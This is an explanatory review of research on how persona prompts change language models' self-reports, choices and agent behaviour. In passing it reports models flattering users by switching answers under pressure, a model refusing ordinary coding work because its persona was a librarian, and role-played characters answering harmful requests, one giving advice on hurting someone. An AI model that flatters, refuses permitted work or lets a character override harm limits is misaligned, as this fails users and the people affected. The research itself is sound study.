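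Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of changes in one model helped predict the changes in another, and found that it mostly didn't. They compared the first model's pattern, adjusted for overall strength, with a simple rule that multiplied all of the second model's base effects by the same number. The first model's pattern predicted worse in 40 of 42 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 29. Knowing that training made one model especially responsive to a stated attitude to life is therefore little help in predicting whether it did the same to another.

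Within a single model, rewording the prompt made old measurements of persona effects less accurate predictors of new ones. Predictions were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the persona does nothing. After a rewording that also moved the persona from "you" to a third person, scores were between 0.69 and 0.81 in five of six trained models. The sixth, Qwen3, scored only 0.28, mainly because the new wording had changed the strength of all the effects. Remeasuring the relationships raised the scores to between 0.75 and 0.84. Changing the worked examples usually reduced accuracy less, and patterns measured for personas in one country remained useful for personas in another.

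Old measurements are therefore still largely useful after an instruction is reworded, but they are less reliable, sometimes much less. For writer roles, a GPT-5 result from a long description of a hopeful writer is only a rough guide to what GPT-5 would write when told "You are a hopeful writer", and a worse guide to what another company's model would write with either instruction. The evidence comes from small open models choosing between two answers, so the drop in reliability could be larger or smaller for whole stories.

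Zhou and colleagues found that in base models, changing a single trait inside a full character profile had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had when the trait stood alone. The word "pessimistic" may therefore change a model's writing much less as one line in a long biography than as the whole role.

A stronger reaction to a role doesn't make the portrayal more accurate. The trained version of a model always reacted more to personas than the base version did, yet in six of eight comparisons with US survey data, it matched real groups' answers less well. Correcting its overconfidence removed nearly all of that disadvantage. But the trained versions still got the direction of differences between groups right only 57 to 70% of the time, about as often as the base versions.

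## Tests that compare what a model says about itself with what it chooses

Some researchers have compared self-reports (a model's answers about its own traits) with the choices the model makes in other tasks, because the two may not match. A personality questionnaire is the easiest way to check whether a model has taken on a role, but a model that rates itself as cynical may still give a town the same odds as one that rates itself as hopeful.

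### Questionnaires and games

The best-known comparison is by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They tested 12 assistant models, six small and six large, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model rated statements about itself from 1 to 5 on two questionnaires. One measured the Big Five traits and the other self-regulation, which is roughly the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

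| Task | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over; good cards add points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | How lopsided the pairings are |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then rates the same answer again | Gap between confidence and accuracy, and between the two ratings |
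| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user argues for the opposite | How often it switches |

In the first part of the study, the models were given no role. Han and colleagues ran each test 27 times per model, including repeats, and varied only the temperature and a bland system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then checked whether runs with a higher score on a trait also showed more or less of a behaviour, and whether the direction matched research on people. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Self-reports therefore seemed to carry some information about choices, but research on people did not help predict the direction of the links.

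### What the two coefficients mean

The second part tested two roles, an agreeable character (for example, "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate") and a character with strong self-regulation. Han and colleagues wrote each role in three styles borrowed from earlier studies and compared it with the bland prompts. Other researchers usually quote the finding that the agreeable role strongly affected self-reported agreeableness (β = 3.95, p < 0.001) but not sycophancy (β = 0.03, p = 0.67).

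These coefficients don't measure how far the role moved each score. They come from a regression that works backwards, using the scores to guess whether a run had the role:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βz

Here p is the probability that the run used the agreeable role, and z is the run's score in standard deviations from the average. A β of 3.95 means that each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the run had the role by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, the multiplier is only 1.03, so how often a model gave in barely helps predict whether it had the role.

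The self-report and behaviour coefficients are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the role affected self-reports 130 times as much as behaviour. The self-report regression used all six trait scores at once, while the behaviour regression used sycophancy alone, and these coefficients grow very large when a score separates two groups almost perfectly. Near-perfect separation is unsurprising here because the agreeableness questions are about being kind and cooperative, which is close to the description already in the role text.

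The 0.03 is only one of several results. Across the three styles of prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one style had a significant effect (p < 0.001). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width with and without the role, a coefficient of 0.32 is a small rise of about a third of a standard deviation. The self-regulation role had no significant effect on the card game in any style.

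### Whether an agreeable character should give way

The conclusion that roles change self-description but not behaviour assumes that an agreeable role should produce sycophancy. Research on people links agreeableness to going along with others, but the role text described the character as compassionate, and a compassionate character facing a moral dilemma has a reason to stand by the kinder answer. The instructions both times were also to give the answer the model believed to be most ethical, which discourages pleasing the user.

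The card game has a similar problem. Its prompt set the goal of scoring as many points as possible, and a disciplined character might work out the best number of cards, as the default assistant might. The role could then appear to have no effect even if the model played it faithfully.

A later experiment found a much clearer link between agreeableness and sycophancy. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every persona's agreeableness on a questionnaire, then played the persona in response to 4,950 prompts where a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users significantly more often, with correlations as high as 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was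 −0.48.

All nine of those models agreed with users less, on average, when given a persona than when they had none. For Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement score was 0.36 out of 1 by default and averaged 0.05 with a persona. Among the personas, the more agreeable half scored roughly 0.08 higher than the less agreeable half. Han and colleagues compared their agreeable role only with the default, so they could easily have missed such a difference between roles.

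Some of the drop from the default may come from how agreement was measured. Shah and colleagues searched replies for keywords to decide whether they agreed, and this may miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual way. Their persona descriptions also covered communication style, so a model playing a "confrontational critic" is largely following its description when it disagrees with users.

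### Whether people are the right yardstick

Han and colleagues checked whether links between traits and choices pointed the same way in models as in people. But these links are weak in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, notes that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. At 0.20, the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour, so a model could copy people perfectly and still seem inconsistent in a modest number of runs.

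Studies of people compare individuals whose personalities differ, whereas the 27 runs of one model differed only in settings and chance. For each model, the test therefore examined whether runs with slightly more agreeable questionnaire answers also had slightly different choices about cards, and there is no strong reason to expect that they would.

Three large models matched the human directions most often: Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 of the 28 links for which human research gives a clear direction (64%), GPT-4o on 19 (68%) and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B on 23 (82%). Only Qwen's result was distinguishable from guessing, which would produce 23 or more matches less than once in a thousand tries. That is hard to dismiss as luck even with 12 models tested, although the traits overlap, so the 28 links are not really independent. The results could mean that larger models have learned more about how traits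 and choices go together in people.

The follow-up gives little support to that idea. It tested 11 models, several of them newer, and only 3 of 88 links between a Big Five trait and a task were significant, when chance alone would produce about four.

Kocielnik and colleagues then tried a questionnaire about the task itself. For example, they asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious. In people, such stated intentions predict behaviour much better than broad traits do. The table shows the correlation between the model's answers and its choices, first when both were in one conversation and then when the task began in a fresh one.

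| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the link between what models said and what they chose averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, which is in the normal human range for intentions. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questionnaire was removed from the model's input. The questions seem to have acted as a mild instruction, since a model asked about a way of behaving tends to adopt it. Qwen3 235B, which had looked most human in the earlier study, fell from +0.72 to −0.14, averaged over the tasks. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link.

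The word-association result is negative because runs in which a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped pairings. People sometimes show a similar reversal when they try hard to suppress a bias. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing a model based on how it describes itself.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 character descriptions. These made self-reports more stable across conversations in 75% of cases, but did not create a link between self-report and choice in any model that had lacked one. The researchers conclude that personas may produce distinct self-reports "without correspondingly distinct behavior". Their test doesn't quite show this, because it measured only whether characters with higher questionnaire scores also chose differently in the expected direction. Characters could make very different choices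 that were unrelated to those scores.

Two other studies from 2026 each tested 25 models and found a gap between self-report and behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its scenarios from the questionnaire statements, so a loose match between question and task can't explain the gap. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* (2026) derived its traits from the behaviour of language models, which answers the objection that human traits are the wrong categories. It also reports that a second language model, used as a judge, can agree with a model's self-report when people would not. Because both studies compare one model with another, they show that self-reports are a poor measure of a model's character, but they don't show that a role leaves its choices unchanged.

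### Roles that did change choices

Several experiments measure a model's choices under different roles and use self-reports only as a side check or not at all. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), Hartley, Hamill and colleagues gave GPT-4o different roles and asked for the smallest sure payment it would accept instead of each of 56 gambles. Each role consisted of adjectives describing one trait at one of several intensities, from low to high.

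They fitted the answers with prospect theory, a standard model of how people make risky decisions. Its value function treats gains and losses differently:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

If α is 1, a fifty-fifty chance of $100 or nothing is worth $50 to the model, assuming it weighs the probabilities correctly. If α is 0.88, the typical value for people, the same gamble is worth about $45, so the model would accept a sure payment of somewhat less than $50 to avoid the risk. λ measures how much larger a loss seems than an equal gain.

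GPT-4o was close to neutral with no role. As the role's openness to experience increased, the model took more risks for gains (α rose, correlation 0.63) and was less averse to losses (λ fell, −0.55). When every outcome was a loss, higher openness correlated with more caution (0.44). Research on people has also found that those who are more open are bolder about gains and more careful about losses.

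The roles could make GPT-4o more cautious than its default, but no role made it prefer a gamble to a sure payment of the same average value when only gains were at stake.

In the older GPT-4-Turbo, more openness went with less risk-taking for gains. This may be because the prompts used different lists of adjectives for low and high openness, such as "socially conservative" for low and "socially progressive" for high. Increasing the intensity within either list changed GPT-4-Turbo's risk-taking roughly as it would change a person's, but switching lists did not.

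An earlier experiment used a more realistic decision. Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, gave GPT-4 every combination of low, medium and high on the Big Five traits, which makes 243 personas. Each had $1,000 to put into one of five companies and could research them first. Three companies were equally good bets on average:

| Company | Return if it succeeds | Chance of losing the money | Average outcome of $1,000 |
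|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5% | 10% | $945 |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% | $945 |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% | $945 |

A persona that picked Emerald over Diamond was therefore taking more risk without a higher average return. The other two companies, one described as eco-conscious and the other as a cutting-edge technology company, were worse investments. Borman and colleagues counted an investment in Emerald or the technology company as risky.

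As in people, the personas' risk-taking rose with openness and extraversion and fell with conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. When the same personas answered survey questions about risk instead, only three of the five traits had effects in the same direction as in people. The personas' choices therefore fitted their roles better than their stated attitudes did, which is roughly the reverse of what *The Personality Illusion* would lead one to expect.

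There are reasons to be cautious about this result. An open persona might have picked the technology company for its novelty rather than its risk. The prompt also named each trait and told the model to respond as a person with that personality would, so GPT-4 may have been applying associations between personality and investing from its training data. Its choices would still have changed, which is what matters for many uses. Some of the personas' behavior also didn't match their traits. Most of the highly neurotic ones did fewer than 5 of a possible 25 pieces of research, although an anxious person would be expected to do more.

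Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) reported the largest effects in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-4.1, roles such as "extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible" for low conscientiousness. This table compares the results for high and low conscientiousness, averaged over several rewordings of the roles.

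| Measure | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the MMLU exam | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Correct first answers in the sycophancy test | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| Admitted a mistake when a user challenged the answer | 29.3% | 76.1% |

Scores on tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement were also lower under the careless role. The exact sizes are uncertain because a worked example in the same paper gives an MMLU gap of nearly 15 points, not 4. But a 47-point difference in how often a model backs down is far too large to be only a change in surface style.

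A role text can also affect choices just by adding words to the input. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) avoids this by changing a model's internal activity to induce a trait, without role text. Benchmark scores moved in the direction that research on people predicts in 14 of 19 comparisons. Random guessing would do that well about one time in thirty. Half of the 14 matches were for openness, so the evidence for the other traits is weak.

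### Why the results differ

How much a role changes a model's choices probably depends a good deal on how directly the role's wording bears on them. "Extremely unsure" is very nearly an instruction to back down when challenged, and "extremely careless" is nearly one to get exam questions wrong. "Compassionate" implies nothing definite about whether to switch sides in a moral dilemma. On this reading, the findings of Fitz and colleagues and Han and colleagues are compatible, because only Fitz and colleagues used a role that described the behaviour they measured.

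Directness can't be the whole explanation, though. Extraversion had a correlation of only 0.28 with risk-taking for gains, less than half that of openness, even though its adjectives seem more relevant to gambling. Hartley and colleagues took their adjectives from the same earlier work as Fitz and colleagues, whose list for high extraversion includes "adventurous and daring", while the openness list has words like "imaginative" and "curious". So GPT-4o seems to have associated open people with risk in a way that goes beyond the literal meaning of the adjectives. A hopeful role might similarly raise the odds a model gives for a town, even if the role instruction doesn't mention odds, but that is a guess from one trait in one model.

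Pooling models can also hide effects. In the first part of *The Personality Illusion*, higher self-reported agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy in small models and more in large ones. Both associations were significant, but they nearly cancelled out when Han and colleagues combined the models. Their test of the agreeable role also combined all 12, so it could have missed opposite effects in small and large models.

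*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) found that the same role can push different models in different directions. He and Liu had models decide on pairs of college applicants and measured how much the decision on the first applicant affected the decision on the second. An agreeable role raised this effect from 0.112 to 0.338 in GPT-4o but lowered it from 0.059 to 0.023 in Llama 3 8B. A neurotic role barely changed GPT-4o's score but raised Llama's to 0.840.

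The form of the answer may matter too. Han and colleagues required a bare number or a yes or no, whereas Hartley and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step and give a reason before naming an amount. Reasoning in character could increase the role's influence on the answer that follows, but none of these studies tested this by running the same task both ways. An easy test for writer roles would be to ask for a town's odds under a hopeful and a cynical role, once as a bare number and once after a paragraph of reasoning.

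There is much less evidence on stated probabilities than on gambles. In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2025, GPT-4o estimated the chance that researchers would solve AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) before 2040. The prompt described the audience as a researcher or a policymaker, and in half of the conditions it added that the aim was to reassure them. Adding this aim raised the estimate by nearly 30% (presumably percentage points), while the audience made little difference. Neither an audience nor an aim is a role in the usual sense, and asking for reassurance comes close to asking for a high number.

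Each condition had only eight runs. If estimates within a condition typically varied by 15 points, a made-up but plausible figure, the difference between two averages of eight runs would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A shift of 30 points would stand out, but a real difference of 10 points between researchers and policymakers could easily go unnoticed. With 100 runs per condition, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. Even then, the results would cover only one question, about a future event that nobody can check yet, in one wording and one model.

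## Tests in which the model acts over many steps

In the experiments on choices, models mostly gave one answer at a time. A model that works as an agent takes many steps, such as opening a file, questioning a witness or buying a share, and each step affects what it sees next. Small effects of a role could add up over these steps, or the task itself could outweigh them.

### One game with three stories

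In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) compared the influence of a role with that of the subject matter. They built three text games with the same rules but different stories: a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer tracks down an IT fault, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

Each game has four stages, which start with the general category of the problem and narrow it down. At every turn, the model picks from a menu that lets it read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between six locations. It can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the game clears everything from the model's input except its last answer.

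The ten personas described styles of learning, such as reading carefully and checking facts, or preferring conversation. Each description was about 80 words long and stayed the same in all three games. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B each played seven scenarios of every game three times under each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions. This table breaks down GPT-4o's actions by type, averaged over the personas. The actions not shown were moves.

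| Action | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models also read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the theft game. Wang and colleagues think these habits come from training data, where medical text is full of consultations and IT text is full of documentation. The IT game has five characters and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain why GPT-4o talked more than four times as much in the disease game. The habits persisted when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with meaningless codes, although they tried this in only seven sessions per game.

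These habits didn't reliably help. In the IT game, reading more was associated with success in all three models. In the disease game, talking more was associated with failure in GPT-4o but with success in Llama.

### How much the story and the persona each explain

The main result is a comparison of shares of variance, which an invented example makes easier to follow. Suppose a careful persona and a quick persona spend these shares of their actions on reading:

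| Persona | Disease outbreak | IT fault |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% | 65% |
| Quick | 20% | 55% |

The overall average is 42.5%. The squared distances of the original figures from that average add up to 1,325. Replacing each figure with the average for its story (25% or 60%) gives a sum of 1,225, so the story explains 1,225/1,325, or 92%, of the variance. The same calculation with the persona averages (47.5% and 37.5%) gives 100/1,325, or 8%. The story therefore explains about 12 times as much of the variance as the persona.

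In the real games, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Among the four actions, the persona explained more than the story only for moving in Llama's games, and the difference was slight.

A persona can have a reliable effect even when its share is small. In the example, the careful persona reads ten points more than the quick one in both stories. Personas mattered a great deal within each real game, explaining up to 64% of the variance in how a model spent its actions. In the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% under one persona to 100% under another.

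Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the persona from 16 measures of behaviour. When they trained and tested it on the same game, it was right about 32% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they trained it on one game and tested it on another, it was right only 10.4% of the time, so they conclude that a persona's effects are largely confined to one story.

The classifier probably exaggerates this. In the invented example, a classifier trained on the disease game would learn that careful agents spend more than 25% of their actions on reading, so it would label both IT agents careful. The real classifier seems to have made a similar error. After training on the IT game, where the models hardly talked, it assigned 97% of the disease sessions to the persona that prefers conversation.

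A second measure avoids this problem by checking whether each persona departs from each game's average in the same ways across games. A score of 1 means the departures are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Llama, the conversational persona scored 0.80, and at least four others scored above 0.33, a level that randomly shuffled personas exceeded only 5% of the time. In GPT-4o, none of the ten personas reached that level. The effects of some roles therefore carry over from one game to another, but this depends heavily on the model.

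### Role words that name actions

Wang and colleagues suspected that a persona carries over when its text mentions something the agent can do. The conversational persona includes the words "conversation" and "discussion", which match the talk action. Wang and colleagues rewrote the persona without those words, so that it "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and ran 63 GPT-4o sessions with each version. Consistency across stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

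That percentage is misleadingly large, because 0.22 was already within the range of chance. The amount of talking is more informative. GPT-4o talked more than average in all three games with both wordings, but with the rewrite the excess was only about 20 to 40% as large. The rewrite is also much harder to understand, so obscure language, rather than missing action words, may explain some of the loss. When the researchers rewrote a second persona, one that examines every available source, consistency fell by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. The 0.86 is puzzling, because the same persona had scored about zero with the same model in the main experiment.

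The story still affected what GPT-4o did when the model was given a direct order. When it was told to spend at least 60% of its actions on one type, it usually increased that type's share, but the share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" do not name an action. If Wang and colleagues are right, either word should change the steps an agent takes, but how it changes them should depend on the task. For example, a pessimistic engineer might read more logs, while a pessimistic detective might question more suspects. This is an inference, because none of the ten personas described a mood or an expectation about the future.

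But two results cast doubt on this explanation. The number of action words in a persona's description didn't significantly predict whether the persona would carry over. And the description of the persona that skims and trusts first impressions contains none of the action words on the researchers' list, yet that persona was the second most consistent of the ten, so a word can evidently imply a way of working without naming an action.

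*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that a trait word can work well when the task is about that trait. Agents chose locations over 120 trials under threat from a predator, with personas such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". Although this sentence names no location or action, agents with more risk-tolerant personas took more risk (rank correlation of at least 0.92). Personas based on the Big Five traits covered only about two thirds of the main personas' range of risk-taking, and they also changed how the agents learned. "Pessimistic" might therefore have a steady effect only in tasks that depend on expecting trouble.

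Emotional tone might matter too. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) found that an agent produced the most valid plans when its emotional state was moderately positive or negative, and fewer toward either extreme. A strongly worded hopeful or cynical role could plausibly also lead to fewer valid plans, though a role isn't the same as an emotional state.

### The librarian who wouldn't write code

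A role can also affect whether a model does the task at all. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts: one with no persona, two describing software engineers, and one describing a research librarian called Linnea. Each task needed only a single reply, so this was not a test of many steps, but refusing to start a task is a large change in how a model acts.

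The biographies were several paragraphs long and gave no instructions about how to write code. Linnea's didn't mention code, because the researchers meant it as a control for the length of the prompt. When given her biography, Claude Opus added a disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies, usually that it was a librarian, not a programmer. In 12 of the 60, it wrote no code. One of those replies began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." GPT-5.5 wrote code without a disclaimer in all 59 of its usable replies.

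The average share of software tests that Claude Opus's code passed fell from 92% to 67%. The 12 replies without code scored zero. If those tasks were otherwise of average difficulty, these replies would account for about three quarters of the drop. All 12 came from three of the four tasks that required writing a program from scratch. When asked to fix or tidy existing code, the model playing the librarian apologised and then did the task.

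Salomon and colleagues call this result exploratory because they noticed the disclaimers while reading the replies and only then decided how to count them. They had registered their other hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a measure because its result looks striking. They tested only one persona of this kind and found the effect in one model. The difference between 55 disclaimers and none is too large to be luck, but we can't tell from it how common such behaviour is across roles or models.

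One engineer persona described a minimalist whose code is usually shorter than his teammates', and it shortened replies by 30% in Claude Opus and 25% in GPT-5.5. So both models responded to the description of a habit, but only Claude Opus acted on what the librarian's identity implied. A model told to be a "cynical writer" might similarly resist a task that doesn't sound like a writer's job, such as going through company accounts, though nobody has tested this.

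Other studies have found that giving an agent an identity can make it perform worse. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave agents demographic identities unrelated to their tasks, and in the worst case performance fell by 26.2%. In *R²A* (2026), one persona, a professional who takes responsibility for results, improved performance on some tasks, barely changed it on others and reduced it on the rest.

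### A chair who decides when to operate

*Consistent but Biased* measured how a role affects a group's decision. Seven agents simulated a hospital department discussing 20 published cases of a condition in which worn discs and bones in the neck compress the spinal cord. The specialists' reports on each case were identical in every run, and only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy changed.

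The chair either had no persona or was autocratic, avoidant or consultative. Each persona had two versions. One gave rules of conduct, such as rejecting objections briskly. The other described only traits, such as anxiety about being blamed, and excluded words like "surgery", "test" and "delay". The study is therefore a second test of whether a role needs to name actions to change what the model does.

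| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned, now or later | Tests ordered per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Autocratic, rules | 93% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Autocratic, traits only | 77.5% | 100% | 2.4 |
| Avoidant, rules | 2% | 88% | 5.1 |
| Avoidant, traits only | 15% | 100% | 4.2 |

The consultative chair didn't differ detectably from the chair with no persona. The effects of the other two personas stayed similar when the researchers reworded the rules, and when they used a different model for the chair and deputy, although they checked this on only ten cases.

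The traits alone kept 57% of the autocratic effect on operating immediately and 76% of the avoidant one, much more than remained after the conversational persona was rewritten. One likely reason is that the choice was narrower. An anxious chair with five possible rulings has an obvious cautious option, while an investigator who "values dialogic sense-making" has to work out what that means for the next step. The trait descriptions also covered much of how the chair decides, including that it tends to stop weighing evidence once it has formed a view.

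Some behaviour appeared mainly when the rules called for it. The avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs under the rules and 7.5% under the traits. Only 40% of the autocratic chair's plans had a fallback under the rules, but all of them did under the traits. The researchers suggest that training may suppress conduct that breaks medical norms, such as passing a decision to the family. The model may instead have needed the rules to name these actions, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

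The avoidant chair is probably the closest thing to a pessimist in any of these tests, because its traits include a strong fear of bad outcomes. It delayed and ordered more tests, but when given only its traits, it still planned surgery in every case. A pessimistic role could similarly make an agent check more before acting without changing its final decision.

The study also shows why consistent results under a role can mislead. All three runs of a case agreed in 50% of cases with no persona and in 90% with the avoidant chair under the rules. But most of that chair's consistency came from giving nearly every patient the same answer. It asked for more tests in 95% of its rulings, so even if it had ruled at random with those odds, all three runs would have agreed about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

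In one case, a 75-year-old man had both a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain, either of which could explain his trouble walking. The chair with no persona reached three different conclusions in three runs, while the autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the fluid. According to the published report, the real patient had that operation but kept getting worse and later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

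### Investors over 102 trading days

*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a role makes a model act consistently over a longer period. Four models traded Apple or Tesla shares through 102 real trading days from early 2025. Each day they received the price, news, company filings and the result of their last decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. They played an overconfident investor, a loss-averse investor and an investor who follows the herd, with five runs per condition.

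All 24 comparisons between a role and no role showed a significant difference in the models' actions. Without a role, GPT-5.4-mini neither bought nor sold Apple stock on 90% of days. The overconfident role made every model trade more often, by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points, and the herd role made models follow recent price movements more closely.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured how distinct the roles were by counting the share of days on which two runs took different actions. They divided the average for pairs of runs in different roles by the average for pairs in the same role. If runs in the same role differ on 10% of days and runs in different roles on 40%, the ratio is 4. A model can get a high ratio by repeating a single action, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean that the model is portraying a stable character who makes decisions. As the overconfident investor in Tesla,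 Gemini 2.5 Flash bought on all 102 days in all five runs, regardless of the news.

GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. When playing an overconfident investor, it acted so differently from run to run, even with identical news and instructions, that its final returns on Tesla typically differed from their average by about 22 percentage points. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning changed the models' behaviour but did not reliably fix either problem.

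The loss-averse role was meant to change how a model responds to events, which is harder than changing how much it trades. The researchers checked whether the role made models more likely to hold after a loss than after a gain, and found no significant effect in any of the eight combinations of model and share. This is weak evidence, because "hold" in the simulation means having no money at stake that day, and positions don't carry over. The models therefore couldn't refuse to sell a falling share, which is the best-known sign of loss aversion.

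A model told to act as an optimistic investor could easily end up always buying, as Gemini did in the role of an overconfident investor. Similarly, a model told to be a hopeful writer might end every story with a reconciliation. It would score well on a test that measured only how reliably readers could tell the hopeful stories from the cynical ones.

### How roles fade in long conversations

In *THEATRON*, each day's prompt repeated the role and briefly summarized the results so far. Most conversations give the role only at the start. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the role as such conversations get longer. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of just over 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life, and others consisted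 of ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the start to the end, and added test questions after each cut. This let them give a model the same questions at every stage without one test affecting the next. Another language model rated how well the replies matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether they stayed in character. The researchers also interviewed the characters to estimate their Big Five traits.

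All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell faster when the user made ordinary requests. The ratings fell less for larger models, but they fell even for the largest. The longest conversations were well under the maximum input length, so hitting that limit didn't cause the drop.

The replies became more like those the same models gave with no role, and the characters' measured traits moved from their reference values toward the default assistant's. The researchers also looked for sets of words that distinguished replies with a role from replies without one, such as "Gaston" and "fights" for the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. They found 41% fewer of these sets by the end of the conversations.

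The change affected which requests the models refused, as well as their style. At the start, models playing a character were more likely than the default assistant to answer harmful requests, but they moved toward the default over time. One model, playing Lestat, gave advice on how to hurt someone when asked at the start, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, models in character also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which was not a move toward the default.

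One of the researchers checked 250 of the judge model's ratings. The researcher agreed closely with the conversation ratings and almost perfectly with the refusal ratings, but agreed with the ratings of general answer quality barely more than expected by chance. The evidence that characters fade is therefore stronger than the evidence that answers improve as the characters fade.

Fading can start well before 100 messages, a length few conversations reach. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds, possibly because the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. However, Ji and colleagues found that in conversations of three to five turns, professional roles made six of eight models better at sticking to their earlier decisions, by about 2 to 8 percentage points.

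The default character can also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models' tone and descriptions of themselves changed during coding sessions of thousands of steps, and that shortening the history to a summary didn't reliably undo the changes. A fair test of whether a hopeful writer role weakens therefore needs a comparison with the default assistant after an equally long conversation, which *Persistent Personas?* included.

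A role's effect also depends on where it appears in the model's input. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) removed a persona from the system prompt but left it in the earlier conversation. Whether the model kept speaking as that character depended on what happened next in the conversation. Several programs for running agents have accidentally lost the system prompt when a user resumed an old session. A user who returned to a half-finished story could then get the next chapter in the default assistant's voice instead of the cynical writer's.

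## Measurements inside the model

The experiments so far compared models' inputs with their outputs. Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can also record its internal activity while it reads a role instruction and writes. These recordings may show whether a role changes more than wording, but interpreting them requires some idea of why roles work.

### Three accounts of why a role works

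On one account, a language model continues a document, and the role instruction is a clue about what sort of author wrote it. On another, the model plays a character as an actor would, and there may be something behind the character with preferences of its own. The third is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who credit earlier writers with the basic idea. Initial training teaches a model many personas, post-training makes some of them far more probable than others, and the prompt shifts the probabilities again:

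P(text | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(text | persona, prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual assistant starts with a probability of 95% and a cynic with 5%. If a role instruction fits the cynic 50 times as well as it fits the assistant, the odds go from 5:95 to 250:95, and the cynic's probability rises to about 72%. The other 28% of replies would still come from the assistant. A more detailed instruction would be stronger evidence, so fewer replies would come from the assistant.

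Nobody seems to have worked these accounts out for writer roles, so the predictions in this table are inferences.

| Account | Themes under "You are a cynical writer" | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues an author's text | Change throughout, including events that no character controls | Follow whatever usually comes next in texts about such a person |
| The model plays a character | Change as far as the part requires, though the actor's own tastes may show | Change too, unless the actor steps out of the part |
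| The prompt shifts the odds among personas | Change along with other habits that cynics in the training text share | Follow from the persona's traits, even if the role names no action |

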